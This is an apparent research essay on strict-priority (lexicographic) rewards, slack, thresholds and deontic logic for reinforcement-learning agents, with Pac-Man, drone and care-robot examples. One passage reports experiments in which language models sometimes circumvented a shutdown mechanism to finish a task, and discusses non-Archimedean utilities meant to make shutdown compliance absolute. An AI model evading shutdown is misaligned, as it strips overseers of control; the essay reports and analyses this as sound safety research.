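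*Beyond the Lower Bound* (Xue, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives two further algorithms for bandits. The first, LexElim-Out, works through the objectives in order and discards arms that are clearly worse. It needs the number of arms that tie at each level as an input. In A, it would stop comparing duty rewards as soon as the shortcut was gone, because that input would be two. Xue and colleagues argue that this requirement is no stronger than the usual assumption in single-reward problems that the best arm is unique. The comparison seems too generous, because if arms have arbitrary real-valued rewards, a unique best arm is to be expected, whereas an exact tie is a coincidence that somebody has to know about.

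The analysis of their second algorithm, LexElim-In, uses a different number, λ. It assumes that no arm beats the lexicographically optimal one on a lower-priority reward by more than λ times that arm's largest loss on a higher-priority reward. With two rewards, λ is the ratio of gain to loss that determined how large a weight had to be in a weighted sum.

Knowing λ also rules out troublesome near-ties. Suppose that λ is 20, and that going right is worse for duty than going left by a small amount ε. Going left would then be correct, but going right would earn 3.7 more for the mission. The assumption allows this only if 3.7 ≤ 20ε, so ε must be at least 0.185. Once the robot is confident that the difference is smaller than 0.185, it can conclude that the two actions tie. But a designer who knows λ could instead have used it to choose a weight and avoided strict ranking.

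Where the assumption holds, the second reward can even speed up learning. Suppose an arm is worse by 0.01 on the first reward and by 0.5 on the second. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a learner that looks only at the first reward needs about 1/0.01² = 10,000 samples to discard it. With λ = 1, Xue and colleagues' bound for LexElim-In uses the larger effective gap of 0.5/(1 + λ) = 0.25, which gives about 1/0.25² = 16 samples.

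### Hardness without noise

A solver can struggle even with exact gradients. In *Functionally Constrained Algorithm Solves Convex Simple Bilevel Problems*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) study minimising one convex function over the minimisers of another. They prove that a large class of gradient methods can't always find a point whose lower-level value is close to the best and whose upper-level value is close to the correct one, whether above or below it.

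For any number of steps T, there is a smooth convex problem on which such a method leaves the upper-level value unchanged after T steps, even though that value starts at least 1/48 from the correct one and the solution is at most 1 away from the starting point. These methods change a coordinate only after some gradient has had a non-zero entry there. The proof uses functions that reveal their coordinates one at a time, so T steps are too few to reach the coordinates that would change the upper-level value.

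Most researchers therefore settle for a one-sided goal, in which the upper-level value may be better than the correct one but not much worse. For smooth functions, the paper's algorithm reaches an accuracy of ε in about 1/√ε steps, up to logarithmic factors. But a "better" value can be misleading. A robot that cuts through the private room in one run out of ten has a duty return of −0.09 and a mission return of 7.56. It meets the one-sided goal with a margin of 0.1 on duty, but it gets more than 6.4 only because it sometimes breaches its duty.

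A finite MDP with known rewards and transitions is easier. In the hall, a policy's mission return can exceed 6.4 by at most about 12.9 times its shortfall in duty, so a small margin on duty allows only a small excess. Zhang, Chen and colleagues note that earlier papers obtained two-sided guarantees by assuming a condition of this kind, under which points that are nearly optimal for the lower level must lie near optimal ones. The robot that can move at any speed v has a weaker version of this property. Its duty reward is −v², so a duty margin of 0.0001 allows a speed of 0.01 and a mission gain a hundred times the margin.

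Neural networks also make the problem nonconvex. In *On the Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonconvex Simple Bilevel Optimization*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) write that guaranteeing a global optimum is generally intractable for such problems. They instead look for points where no small change can substantially improve the upper level without harming the lower level more. That is a reasonable target for an algorithm, but it weighs a gain in one objective against a loss in the other, which strict priority forbids.

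### The car that never leaves the garage

The estimation problem would disappear if the robot knew all the values exactly, but real differences in risk would remain, and exact knowledge would make their effect worse.

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler give the example of a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions. It can drive to the passenger's destination or stay in the garage. Every trip carries some chance of a collision, so if staying in the garage carries none, strict priority keeps the car there.

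Suppose a collision has a duty reward of −1 and each trip has a one-in-a-million chance of a collision. Driving then has a duty value of −0.000001 and staying has a value of 0. Staying is the only optimal action in the garage, so the mission reward has no effect on the choice, however large it is. A car with poor estimates and a tolerance of 0.01 would treat the two values as tied and drive for the mission reward. As it learned more and reduced its tolerance, it would eventually stop driving.

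The same thing happens between two acceptable routes. If one road is a minute quicker but has one more collision per billion trips, the car must take the slower road. In an environment where chance affects everything, two actions rarely carry exactly the same risk. The hall has ties only because its moves never fail and its duty rewards take only two values.

### The case for strict priority

The strongest reason for strict priority is that no amount of another reward should justify breaching some duties. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) make this case for obeying shutdown instructions in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes circumvented a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

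Suppose a designer subtracts 100 from a robot's utility for evading shutdown. If finishing the task is worth 101, a robot that maximises expected utility will still evade shutdown. Raising the penalty to a million only raises how valuable the task must be. Ordinary utilities have the Archimedean property, which means that enough copies of a small gain will always exceed a large loss. Benavoli and colleagues drop this property by ranking utilities lexicographically, so that no task can make up for evading shutdown. They add that many ethical theories contain priorities of this kind.

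In their proposal, whether shutting down or staying on is better depends on which one the human tells the robot to do. If the robot were rewarded just for being off, it might try to get itself switched off.

A second argument for a strict ranking is that the designer needs less information. Skalse and colleagues point out that the designer doesn't have to know beforehand how much safety the environment permits. The designer also doesn't have to estimate the largest mission reward the robot might encounter, which would be necessary to set a weight. This matters most when the robot may meet situations that nobody foresaw.

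Strict priority protects a duty from small risks as firmly as from deliberate breaches. Most people would accept that a car must not run somebody over to save its passenger ten minutes, but very few would conclude that it must not drive because driving carries a small risk of hitting someone. Benavoli and colleagues suggest that a language model's system prompt, the developer's instructions, might have strict priority over the user's. If that priority applied to the probability of complying, the model would have to refuse any request with the slightest chance of leading it to misread the developer's instructions.

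A defender of strict priority can answer that the garage example misstates the duty. Drivers have a duty to drive carefully, not to minimise collisions at any cost. If the first reward penalises only careless driving, every careful trip has a duty return of 0, just like staying in the garage, so the choice between them depends on the mission reward. The shutdown instruction is similar, since the robot can simply comply.

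This answer is good as long as the agent can comply perfectly in more than one way, but it is weaker when compliance depends on chance. For example, a robot that must never enter a private room may misread a door sign. Every walk down the corridor then carries a small risk of a breach, so the safest course is to stand still. A strict ranking therefore seems best suited to duties about the agent's own deliberate acts, and poorly suited to outcomes that the agent can only make more or less likely.

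### Slack

The usual remedy is slack, a loss in the first reward that the designer will accept. Zhang and colleagues, who combine worst-case and summed costs, credit Wray and colleagues (2015) with a relaxed form of lexicographic value iteration. The designer can apply slack to the whole return or to each decision, with quite different results.

In Skalse and colleagues' definition for whole returns, the first step keeps every policy whose J1 is within ε of the maximum, and the second maximises J2 among those. This is a constrained problem with threshold J1\* − ε, so the designer chooses how much safety to give up without needing to know the maximum achievable. The best policy may have to be randomised. Suppose a trip gives a reward of 10 and has a two-in-a-million chance of a collision, and the slack is one in a million. A deterministic policy has to keep the car in the garage, since driving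 carries twice the permitted risk. A policy that tosses a fair coin to decide whether to drive meets the limit exactly and earns 5 on average.

The reason is the same as for the duty threshold of −0.45 in the hall, because the constraint set by the slack cuts through the polytope of visit frequencies between its deterministic corners. If the decision comes up every day, the car can drive every second day instead of tossing a coin, but it then needs a memory of what it did the day before.

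Slack for each decision is the tolerance τ of lexicographic Q-learning, used here deliberately rather than to absorb errors. Each state again has its own list of permitted actions, so a second pass of value iteration finds a deterministic policy. But the choice becomes all or nothing. The car never drives with a slack of one in a million and always drives with three in a million.

Losses at each decision also add up to a total of at most τ/(1−γ). With γ = 0.999, a slack of three in a million per trip allows a total loss of up to 0.003. Setting τ = (1−γ)·ε keeps the total within ε, but may exclude policies that the total would permit. In the hall, a total slack of 0.9 permits going left and cutting through the private room. The matching slack per decision is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and no action that breaches a duty is within 0.09 of the best.

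A designer shouldn't use the same number for estimation error and for acceptable risk. The tolerance for estimation error should shrink as the agent gathers data, because otherwise the agent keeps taking actions that it has enough data to recognise as worse. The slack for acceptable risk must not shrink, or strict priority returns and the car stays in the garage. It might be sensible to use the acceptable risk as a fixed minimum and add a margin for error that decreases over time.

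### Thresholds

Another remedy is to set the acceptable level of risk directly. If a regulator accepts one collision in 100,000 trips, the car can treat every safer trip as equally good for duty. A trip with a one-in-a-million risk of collision then ties with staying in the garage, and the car chooses between them by how well each serves the mission.

A threshold also makes certainty possible again, because a learner can confirm that a risk is below a fixed limit, unless the risk exactly equals that limit, whereas it can never confirm that two unknown values are equal. Hüyük and Tekin adapt one of their algorithms to a bandit in which an arm only has to be good enough on each objective, and its regret again stays bounded over time.

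The drawback is that the car ignores all differences below the limit. It would accept nine collisions in a million trips rather than one if that let it arrive a second earlier. The designer must also know what the environment allows, which strict priority was meant to make unnecessary. Tercan and Prabhu describe further faults of thresholds on action values. For example, on some routes no action ever meets the threshold.

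### Weaker weights in Pac-Man

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler prefer a third remedy, which ranks the norms but lets a large improvement in a less important norm outweigh a small loss in a more important one. They test it in the arcade game Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze and earns 10 points for each of 55 food pellets eaten, plus 500 for eating them all. Two ghosts wander at random, and touching one normally ends the game with a loss of 500 points. Eating either of two power pellets scares the ghosts for a while, and the player can then eat the ghosts for 200 points each.

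The study combines four rules into six sets, called norm bases:

- "Vegan" forbids eating ghosts.
- A permission allows the player to eat the blue ghost. Together with "vegan", it makes up the "vegetarian" norm base.
- "Hungry" requires the player to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100.
- "Penalty" requires the player to stop for one turn after eating a ghost.

"Hungry" conflicts with "vegan" and takes priority over it. As in the group's earlier work on restraining bolts, the agent loses a fixed amount of reward for every breach. In their search for suitable amounts, Neufeld and colleagues score the agents' behaviour with a metric ζ:

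ζ = (average return)/(highest possible return) + Σ b^w(i) · (average compliance with norm i)

Compliance is 1 if the agent never breaches the norm and 0 if it breaches it as often as possible. The rank w(i) is higher for more important norms, and two norms may share a rank. The base b sets how strict the ranking is. At b = 1 everything counts equally, and as b grows the metric approaches a lexicographic order. Neufeld and colleagues use b = 10. With "hungry" at rank 2 and "vegan" at rank 1, one percentage point of compliance with "hungry" counts as much as ten points of compliance with "vegan", or as the entire range of game scores.

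For each norm base, they tried 100 sets of penalties between 50 and 5,000, training five agents with each set and testing each agent on 1,000 games. Training one agent for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, so a norm base whose agents each need 20 million steps takes about 2,500 core-hours. With "vegan" alone, larger penalties reduced both breaches and scores until both levelled off. With "hungry" and "vegan" together, too large a penalty for eating ghosts made the agent neglect the more important duty to eat one.

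### What the study shows about strict priority

The evidence about strictness comes from a sensitivity analysis of b for the norm base that combines "hungry" with "vegetarian". For each value of b, Neufeld and colleagues worked out which set of penalties, among those they had already tried, would score best. As b increased, compliance with "hungry" improved only marginally, while compliance with "vegetarian" became much worse. Scores rose slightly because the agent ate more ghosts.

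We would expect this pattern from the garage argument. The player can satisfy both norms by eating the blue ghost in time. But chasing whichever ghost is nearer presumably gives it a slightly better chance of meeting the deadline, and under a nearly strict ranking that is enough to justify eating the forbidden one.

Estimation error could produce the same pattern. With a large b, the metric ranks highest the penalties with the best measured compliance with "hungry", even if they lead only slightly. Each measurement comes from only five trained agents, so some of those leads will be due to chance. In those cases, the top-ranked penalties allow many more breaches of "vegetarian" without a real improvement on "hungry". The analysis doesn't separate the two explanations. It also only rescores existing agents, and nobody trained a strictly lexicographic agent in Pac-Man for comparison. The study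 supports a moderate b as a practical choice but gives only indirect evidence about what strict priority would do.

### What it shows about the learning algorithms

Neufeld and colleagues trained agents with DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) and PPO. The table gives averages over 20 agents, each tested on 10,000 games. The fourth column counts ghosts eaten in breach of "vegan" or "vegetarian".

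| Norms | Algorithm | "Hungry" breaches per game | Forbidden ghosts per game | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 0.65 | | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 0.73 | | 85% | 1,498 |
| Hungry, vegan | DQN | 0.41 | 0.09 | 18% | 44 |
| Hungry, vegan | PPO | 0.04 | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| Hungry, vegan, penalty | DQN | 0.12 | 0.86 | 77% | 856 |
| Hungry, vegan, penalty | PPO | 0.03 | 1.10 | 90% | 1,030 |
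| Hungry, vegetarian | DQN | 0.17 | 0.21 | 89% | 1,223 |
| Hungry, vegetarian | PPO | 0.05 | 0.40 | 86% | 1,194 |

Under "hungry" and "vegan", the PPO agents usually ate one ghost, as the more important norm requires, and ate more than one in only 5.6% of games. This is close to what a strict ranking of the two norms would require, and the agents still won 82% of their games.

The DQN agents won only 18% of games. They breached "hungry" in about 41% and ate a ghost in at most 9%. In the remaining half, they neither ate a ghost nor reached a score of 100, so the duty to eat one never fell due. Strict priority can't be why these agents seem to comply by achieving little, because the PPO agents played well under the same norms and penalties.

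The penalties are part of the explanation. Neufeld and colleagues searched for them with PPO, which had done better in preliminary tests, and then reused them for DQN. A search with DQN might have found penalties that suit it better. DQN also seems to have trouble when a punishment comes long after the mistake that caused it, as happens with "hungry". When the agents learned from images of the game, DQN produced no good policies for the conflicting norms, which Neufeld and colleagues attribute to this delay. DQN isn't weaker in general, since it won slightly more games than PPO under "vegan" alone (93% against 89%).

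The conflict between the norms also cannot explain the 18% by itself. With the "penalty" norm added, and with penalties from a separate search, DQN won 77% of its games, even though the conflict remained and the agent had one more rule to follow.

Even an apparent trade-off between two norms may come from poorly chosen penalties. Neufeld and colleagues tested an alternative set of penalties for "hungry" and "vegetarian" with DQN. Compared with the original penalties, these reduced breaches of "hungry" from 0.17 to 0.08 per game and breaches of "vegetarian" from 0.21 to 0.05, while the share of games won stayed at about 89%.

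## What is a deontic reward, and why may the designer not have it?

In every example so far, somebody had written down the duty reward. In Makarova and Abbas's problem, the designer has only a mission reward and a rule, such as "medication follows breakfast". The deontic reward comes from the logic the designer uses to write the rule, because in that logic an agent's duties derive from maximising a value.

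### Moments, histories and choices

Deontic logics are formal systems for reasoning about obligation, permission and prohibition. The relevant one here belongs to the stit ("sees to it that") family, which distinguishes what an agent brings about from what merely happens.

A stit model is a tree of possible futures. A moment is a point where the agent may have to decide, and a history is a complete path through the tree. An action is the set of histories that remain possible after the agent takes it, so the actions available at a moment divide the histories through that moment into separate groups. Two histories that split only at a later moment must belong to the same group, because the agent can't yet choose between them. The agent sees to it that A if A is true in every history in its chosen action.

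*Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2022) gives an abstract example that is easiest to read as a coin game. The agent can bet on a fair coin or go to a second table and choose again.

| First action | Second action | Possible payments | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the fair coin | | 10 or 5, equally likely | 7.5 |
| Go to the second table | Take the sure payment | 7 | 7 |
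| Go to the second table | Bet on a biased coin | 8 (probability 0.7) or 4 (0.3) | 6.8 |

An agent that bets on the fair coin sees to it that it bets, but doesn't see to it that the coin lands heads. An agent that goes to the second table hasn't yet seen to it that it bets, because it may still take the sure payment.

### From best actions to duties

John Horty's 2001 account of obligation assigns a value to each history. An agent ought to see to it that A if every optimal action guarantees A. As *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) notes, an agent with finitely many actions has at least one optimal action, so there is always an action on which to base the obligation.

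Horty ranks actions by dominance. With a single agent, one action dominates another if its worst history is at least as good as the other's best, and the reverse is not true. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it. In the coin game, the fair coin may pay 5 when the second table could have paid 8, and the second table may pay 4 when the fair coin could have paid 10. Neither action dominates, so both are optimal, and the agent has no duty to bet. Dominance does not depend on the odds, so both actions would still be optimal if the fair coin were replaced by one that almost always paid 10.

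Expected Act Utilitarianism (EAU), the logic Shea-Blymyer and Abbas introduced in 2022, replaces dominance with expected value. The fair coin has an expected value of 7.5, while the second table is worth 7, the value of its better choice. Only the fair coin is optimal, so the agent ought to bet.

The values in EAU can express any standard, so despite its name, EAU does not assume that utilitarianism is the right moral theory. Abarca and Broersen's *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) likewise treats "deontic utility" as a basic notion and does not identify it with an agent's preferences.

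Basing duties on one action at a time has the odd result that an agent may have no duty to make the later choice that makes its current action optimal. Suppose the sure payment were 10 instead of 7. Going to the second table would then be optimal because the agent could take the 10 there. But the agent would have no duty to take it, since going to the table also leaves the biased coin open. The action's value is calculated on the assumption that the agent will choose well later, but the test for a duty doesn't use that assumption.

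*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) removes this mismatch by adapting Horty's strategic ought. The agent ought to ensure A if every optimal strategy guarantees A, where an optimal strategy picks an optimal action at every moment. In the changed game, the agent then ought to take the 10. The strategic ought also suits reinforcement learning better, because an agent normally follows one policy from start to finish.

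### Duties with probabilities

In EAU, "ought" implies "can", because a duty describes what the agent's best available actions guarantee. This is a problem when the outcome depends on chance. If a gust of wind may push a drone over a playground, the drone cannot guarantee that it will stay away, so it cannot have a duty to guarantee it.

EAU therefore states the content of a duty in PCTL, Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic. PCTL starts from facts about states, such as "the drone is over the playground", and combines them with "not", "and" and words about time: next, until, eventually (F) and always (G). The operator P then sets a bound on the probability. The drone's duty might be:

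⊗[α s-stit: P≥0.75( G ¬playground )]

The sign ⊗ means "ought", α is the drone, and "s-stit" means that the drone ensures something through its whole strategy. The formula requires the drone to ensure that its probability of never entering the playground is at least 0.75.

To explain why a threshold should be 0.75 rather than 0.76, Makarova and Abbas say that engineers often derive such thresholds from component failure rates and a wider argument about what risk is acceptable. This is a good answer for a drone with a hazardous cargo. It is less convincing for their other examples, respect for private spaces and ideas of decency, because a designer can't use failure rates to decide how often a robot may walk in on somebody.

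### From a decision process to a tree

To apply the logic to a learning agent, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas unroll its MDP into a tree:

1. The starting state becomes the first moment.
2. Every later visit to a state becomes a new moment, so a state that the agent visits five times on one path appears there five times.
3. Each action available in the state becomes a set of histories, namely all those that may follow it.
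4. The transition probabilities become the probabilities of moving from one moment to the next.
5. The value of a history is the discounted sum of its rewards.

The value of an action K in the tree is then

Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′|m)·( R(m′) + γ·max Q(K′) )

where m is the current moment, m′ a possible next one, and K′ ranges over the actions available there. Apart from counting each reward on arrival in a state, this is the ordinary equation for optimal action values. An action is therefore optimal in the tree exactly when it is optimal in the MDP, and optimal strategies correspond to optimal policies in the same way. An agent has a duty if its optimal policies produce behaviour that satisfies the formula, and it meets the duty by acting optimally.

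For the robot in the hall, this definition gives different duties depending on which column of rewards we use. With the duty rewards, every optimal strategy finishes the job properly, so the robot ought to ensure that it never enters the private room. It has no duty to go right, because going left is also optimal. With the mission rewards, the only optimal strategy goes left and cuts through the private room, so the robot ought to cut through it.

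### Checking whether an agent has a duty

The second result is useful for the 2022 paper's purpose, which is to find out which duties a reward has implicitly given an agent, even though it looks absurd as ethics. A designer who expects a nurse robot to have a duty to help patients might be surprised that it also has a duty to speed off afterwards at least 40% of the time.

The 2024 algorithm checks a strategic duty in three steps. It finds an optimal policy by value iteration, then deletes all the actions that the policy doesn't use. This leaves a Markov chain, a random process with no choices. The program Storm then tests whether the chain satisfies the PCTL formula, and if it does, the agent has the duty.

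The definition refers to all optimal policies, but the algorithm keeps only one, breaking ties by a fixed rule. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas acknowledge this simplification and say that the check could cover every optimal policy instead. This matters for deontic rewards because the mission can influence the choice of policy only when policies tie. With the duty rewards in the hall, a checker that broke the tie towards "left" would report that the robot has a duty to go left. For a simple probability bound, the fix is to keep every action in o(s) and test the worst case over the remaining policies.

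The researchers tested the method's speed on a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and over three million transitions. For the seven formulas whose times they list, checking a duty took 21 to 25 seconds on an old laptop processor. Checking whether any strategy could ensure the formula took 47 to 63 seconds, probably because that check keeps all the actions in the model. The formulas concern the pole's angle and the cart's position, so the test is about scale and has no ethical content.

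A larger difficulty is that an agent has too many duties. Anything that every optimal action guarantees counts as one, including things that no action could prevent. Even short formulas can produce more than 100,000 candidates, and most of the randomly generated duties in the 2022 paper were trivial. One was about staying in a walled-off cell that the agent could never enter. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore built a search that learns from a designer's scores which duties are interesting. In a pilot study with four graduate students, the duties it proposed scored 66 out of 100 on average, against about 13 for random ones. The sample is very small, but the gap is large, and it shows how much wider "ought" is in EAU than in ordinary speech.

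### Changing a policy to meet a duty

The second algorithm of 2024 starts from a duty that the designer imposes. For example, a drone carries hazardous medical material to a hospital in high winds. It earns 10 at the hospital and loses 1 everywhere else, and each move goes in the intended direction only 70% of the time. The shortest route passes over a playground, and the fastest way to avoid it takes almost twice as long. The designer requires the drone to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.75, and no policy can achieve a probability above 0.998.

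The algorithm treats the probability of each action in each state as an adjustable number. It calculates how a small change in these numbers would affect the chance of meeting the duty, and how it would affect the expected mission reward. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas compare three ways of using the two gradients or the policies they lead to:

- Line search mixes the safest policy with the mission-optimal one in 100 steps, and keeps the best mixture that meets the threshold.
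- The average-gradient method moves in the average of the two directions.
- The alternating method improves safety while the drone is below the threshold, and the mission reward otherwise.

| Policy | Chance of avoiding the playground | Expected mission reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mission-optimal | near 0 | 142 |
| Line search | near 1 | about 110 |
| Average gradient | near 1 | just under 110 |
| Alternating gradient | about 0.75 | almost 120 |

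Line search gained nothing because mixing in a little of the mission-optimal policy at first lowered both figures, and the best acceptable mixture was the safest policy itself. The alternating method earned almost 10% more than the other two, but by accepting the lower safety that the threshold allowed, and its drone flew over the playground about one time in four. Its safety also oscillated around 0.75, so a designer should check the policy at which training stops.

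A further experiment used 24 random grids in which the agent had to discover the rewards. Each coin was worth 5 points, and the agent's duty was to avoid all of them with a probability above 0.75. During exploration, a shield blocked any action that would breach the duty. With the shield alone, the agent learned a policy whose chance of compliance without the shield fell below 0.2 on average. Alternating gradients did much better, but the average chance levelled out below 0.75, so at least some agents still needed the shield.

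In a variant of the drone's task, the drone was allowed to fly over the playground if it also visited a checkpoint where staff inspected the cargo. Policies that went to the checkpoint earned less than 40, so the algorithm selected a policy that avoided the playground. Policies here depend only on the drone's current position, so the drone could not behave differently after the inspection. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that the checkpoint would have been the better option if the drone could remember the visit.

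### The argument for a deontic reward

If we take the mission reward as the value in EAU, the checker finds that the drone has no duty to avoid the playground. The drone's optimal policy almost always crosses the playground, so it has the opposite duty, to keep its chance of avoiding the playground below 0.75. EAU also rules out conflicting duties, since an optimal strategy cannot guarantee both A and not-A. The designer's rule can therefore count as something the drone ought to do only if it comes from a different value.

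Makarova and Abbas supply one. Their argument runs as follows:

1. In EAU, an agent ought to ensure whatever is true under all its optimal actions, and "optimal" means having the highest expected value.
2. In an MDP, it is natural to take that value to be the expected discounted return under some reward.
3. The mission reward is not the reward in question, because the policy that serves the mission best may breach the duty.
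4. So there is another reward, R_d, which gives rise to the duty.
5. Meeting the duty means acting optimally for R_d.
6. The best policy for the mission that meets the duty is therefore the policy with the highest mission return among those that maximise the return under R_d.

The last line is the bi-level problem. The next section covers whether step 5 follows from step 1 and whether a suitable R_d always exists.

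Makarova and Abbas call step 2 natural but not essential, and point to van Berkel and Lyon's *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019), which does without utilities. *Refining Labelled Systems for Modal and Constructive Logics with Applications* (2021) explains how "ought" works in logics of this kind. For an agent, "the apartment door ought to be open" means that the door would be open in an ideal world for that agent. Whoever builds the model specifies directly which possibilities are ideal, and doesn't have to say how much better they are than the rest.

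A designer who uses such a logic can state the same rule about the playground and look for the best mission policy that satisfies it. The problem would still be constrained, but there would be no reason to call it bi-level. The case for R_d thus depends on deriving duties from values. Makarova and Abbas don't need R_d in practice either, since their algorithm works directly with the rule.

### Why people can state the rule but not the reward

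The home-care robot can do its three tasks (medication, shower and breakfast) in six orders. The rule that medication follows breakfast leaves three of them, and the expectation that breakfast follows the shower leaves one. Anyone who knows the household can look at what the robot did in a morning and tell whether it got the order right.

A first attempt at the reward is to subtract 1 whenever the robot gives the reminder before breakfast. The robot's state must then record whether the person has eaten and whether today is a fasting day, when the rule doesn't apply. Both are easy enough to add once somebody has thought of them, but if the designer forgets fasting days, the robot will spend them waiting for the person to eat and won't give the reminder.

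The shower is harder because breakfast should follow it only "on most days". Under strict priority, even the smallest penalty for the reverse order rules it out on every day the robot can avoid it. With no penalty, the robot may use the reverse order every day. The designer could add a count of recent exceptions to the state and penalise the third in a week, but someone who says "most days" rarely has such a number in mind. PCTL also needs a number, though it can express the expectation as a probability.

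The robot may let the person linger over her coffee, so the deontic reward should not penalise waiting. But the robot chooses whichever behaviour earns the most mission reward among those its duties allow, and the mission reward favours speed. The robot would therefore hurry her whenever that saved time. If her family thinks the robot must not do this, they have to state an obligation, because a permission only gives the robot an option.

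A reward also has to rank bad outcomes. Suppose there is no food in the house, so the robot can either give the reminder before breakfast or skip it. If each carries a penalty of 1, they tie, and the robot chooses between them by speed, because that is what the mission reward measures, although the question is medical. The rule "medication follows breakfast" doesn't rank them. In EAU, the designer can state a separate duty for such cases. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the example of a medicine cabinet that ought to be full. If it isn't, the agent ought to ensure that it places an order next.

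Makarova and Abbas conclude that designing a reward with the right balance is "full of pitfalls", and that obligations and permissions need a more abstract language. However, in their review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik found that changing the reward was the most common way to make an agent behave ethically, and that most of the papers did not explicitly state their ethical specification. Without one, nobody can check whether the policies that are optimal for a reward are the ones that meet the duty.

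### What "unknown" can mean

Makarova and Abbas say that they "do not actually have" R_d. The simplest explanation is that nobody has written it down. The person in the robot's care and her family may have settled views about every morning that could occur, but the designer hasn't asked about enough of those mornings. In that case, it would help to ask more questions and to watch how a good human carer does the job.

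Many rewards can also fit the same duty. In the hall, a penalty of 1 for entering the private room gives the same lists of optimal actions as a penalty of 5 or 500, so there is no single R_d to discover. Any of these penalties will do in that hall, because strict priority uses only the lists. The differences matter when somebody tries to infer the reward from behaviour and use it elsewhere.

There may also be no reward that expresses the duty, as with Skalse and Abate's task "always go in the same direction". For such a duty, questioning the family for longer will not produce R_d, so the lower level of the bi-level problem has no reward to maximise.

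## Is there a reward behind every duty?

Makarova and Abbas write that satisfying an obligation means "by definition" acting optimally for R_d. If so, the optimal policies for R_d are exactly the ones that meet the agent's duties.

Under Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's definition of duty in EAU, an agent ought to ensure A if and only if every optimal strategy guarantees A. If A is a duty, then every optimal policy satisfies it, but a policy that satisfies it need not be optimal.

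The algorithm of Makarova and Abbas searches all feasible policies, meaning those that satisfy the rule. The bi-level problem allows only policies that are optimal for R_d. The two searches are certain to agree for every mission only if these two sets of policies are the same.

### What the missing step costs

Suppose the rule in the hall is that the robot must finish its job properly, and R_d penalises the shortcut and the private room by 1 and going right by 0.5. The only optimal course is then to go left and finish properly. Every optimal strategy obeys the rule, so the robot has the duty that the designer wanted. But going right and finishing properly also obeys the rule, and earns a mission return of 6.4 instead of 2.7. The robot loses 3.7 because R_d also creates a duty to go left, which the designer did not want.

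The same thing can happen with a natural choice of R_d. In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's drone experiment, a policy that took the permitted risk of crossing the playground earned almost 10% more than the safest one. If R_d simply rewards safety, only the safest policies are optimal, so the drone can't earn that extra reward.

A designer can always choose an R_d that avoids this loss for a given mission by finding the best feasible policy and penalising every action that departs from it. The bi-level problem then has the right answer, but the designer must solve the original problem first to construct R_d.

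This construction also shows that a rule needs to meet only a weak condition to count as a duty in EAU. If at least one deterministic policy satisfies the rule in a known environment, the designer can make that policy the only optimal one, and the agent then ought to ensure that the rule is satisfied.

There is an exception if R_d depends only on the state, as it does in Makarova and Abbas's paper. Suppose a care robot has time for one visit, and a rule requires resident B's chance of receiving it to be between 0.4 and 0.6. The robot can visit B, visit C, or press a button that picks B or C at random. The button's value is the average of the other two, so pressing it can be optimal only if visiting B and visiting C are also optimal, and both of those break the rule. A reward for pressing the button would solve this, unless the robot has to do the randomising itself. Skalse and Abate point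 out that no reward of the usual kind makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy.

Matching the whole feasible set is a much stronger requirement, and whether a reward can meet it depends on the rule. Three small invented examples show the possibilities for deterministic policies, the only kind Makarova and Abbas consider.

### Never entering a bad state

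Suppose at least one policy satisfies the rule "with probability 1, never enter a bad state". Let R_d be −1 for entering a bad state and 0 otherwise. A policy that satisfies the rule has a return of 0. A policy that first enters a bad state at step t with probability p > 0 has a return of at most −p·γ^t, which is below 0. The optimal policies from the starting state are therefore exactly those that satisfy the rule.

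The feasible policies also form a product set, apart from what they do in states they never reach. In each state from which the robot can still stay safe, the allowed actions are those that lead only to other such states. Whether an action is allowed does not depend on what the robot does in other states. For rules of this kind, Makarova and Abbas's claim is correct, and the duty column for the hall is an example.

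### Eventually reaching a goal

Another example is the rule "with probability 1, eventually reach the goal". A coin toss starts the robot in state 1 or state 2. In each, it can go to the goal or cross to the other state. Three of the four policies satisfy the rule. The one that crosses in both states fails, because the robot goes back and forth forever.

These three policies aren't a product set, because crossing is acceptable in state 1 or in state 2 but not in both. The robot may start in either state, so a policy can be optimal only if it is optimal from both. Any discounted reward that makes the three good policies optimal must therefore make the looping policy optimal too.

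The table shows what happens when a designer tries, with γ = 0.9. Each entry averages over the two starting states.

| In state 1 | In state 2 | Reaches the goal? | 1 for the goal | 1 for the goal, 0.1 per crossing | 1 for the goal, 0.1 for the first crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| goal | goal | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| cross | goal | yes | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| goal | cross | yes | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| cross | cross | no | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

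If only reaching the goal is rewarded, crossing first is no longer optimal because it delays that reward. Even if the mission gave a reward of 5 for crossing from state 1 to state 2, the robot would forgo it, although the rule permits it to cross once. Adding a reward of 0.1 per crossing exactly offsets the delay, but crossing endlessly then earns 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, the same as going straight to the goal.

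The reward in the last column works, but it depends on whether the robot has crossed before, so it isn't a function of the current state and action. Assigning a value to each whole history also works, such as 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. Using the long-run average works too, if the robot stays at the goal and collects 1 per step there. The obstacle is combining discounting with a reward that depends only on the current state and action.

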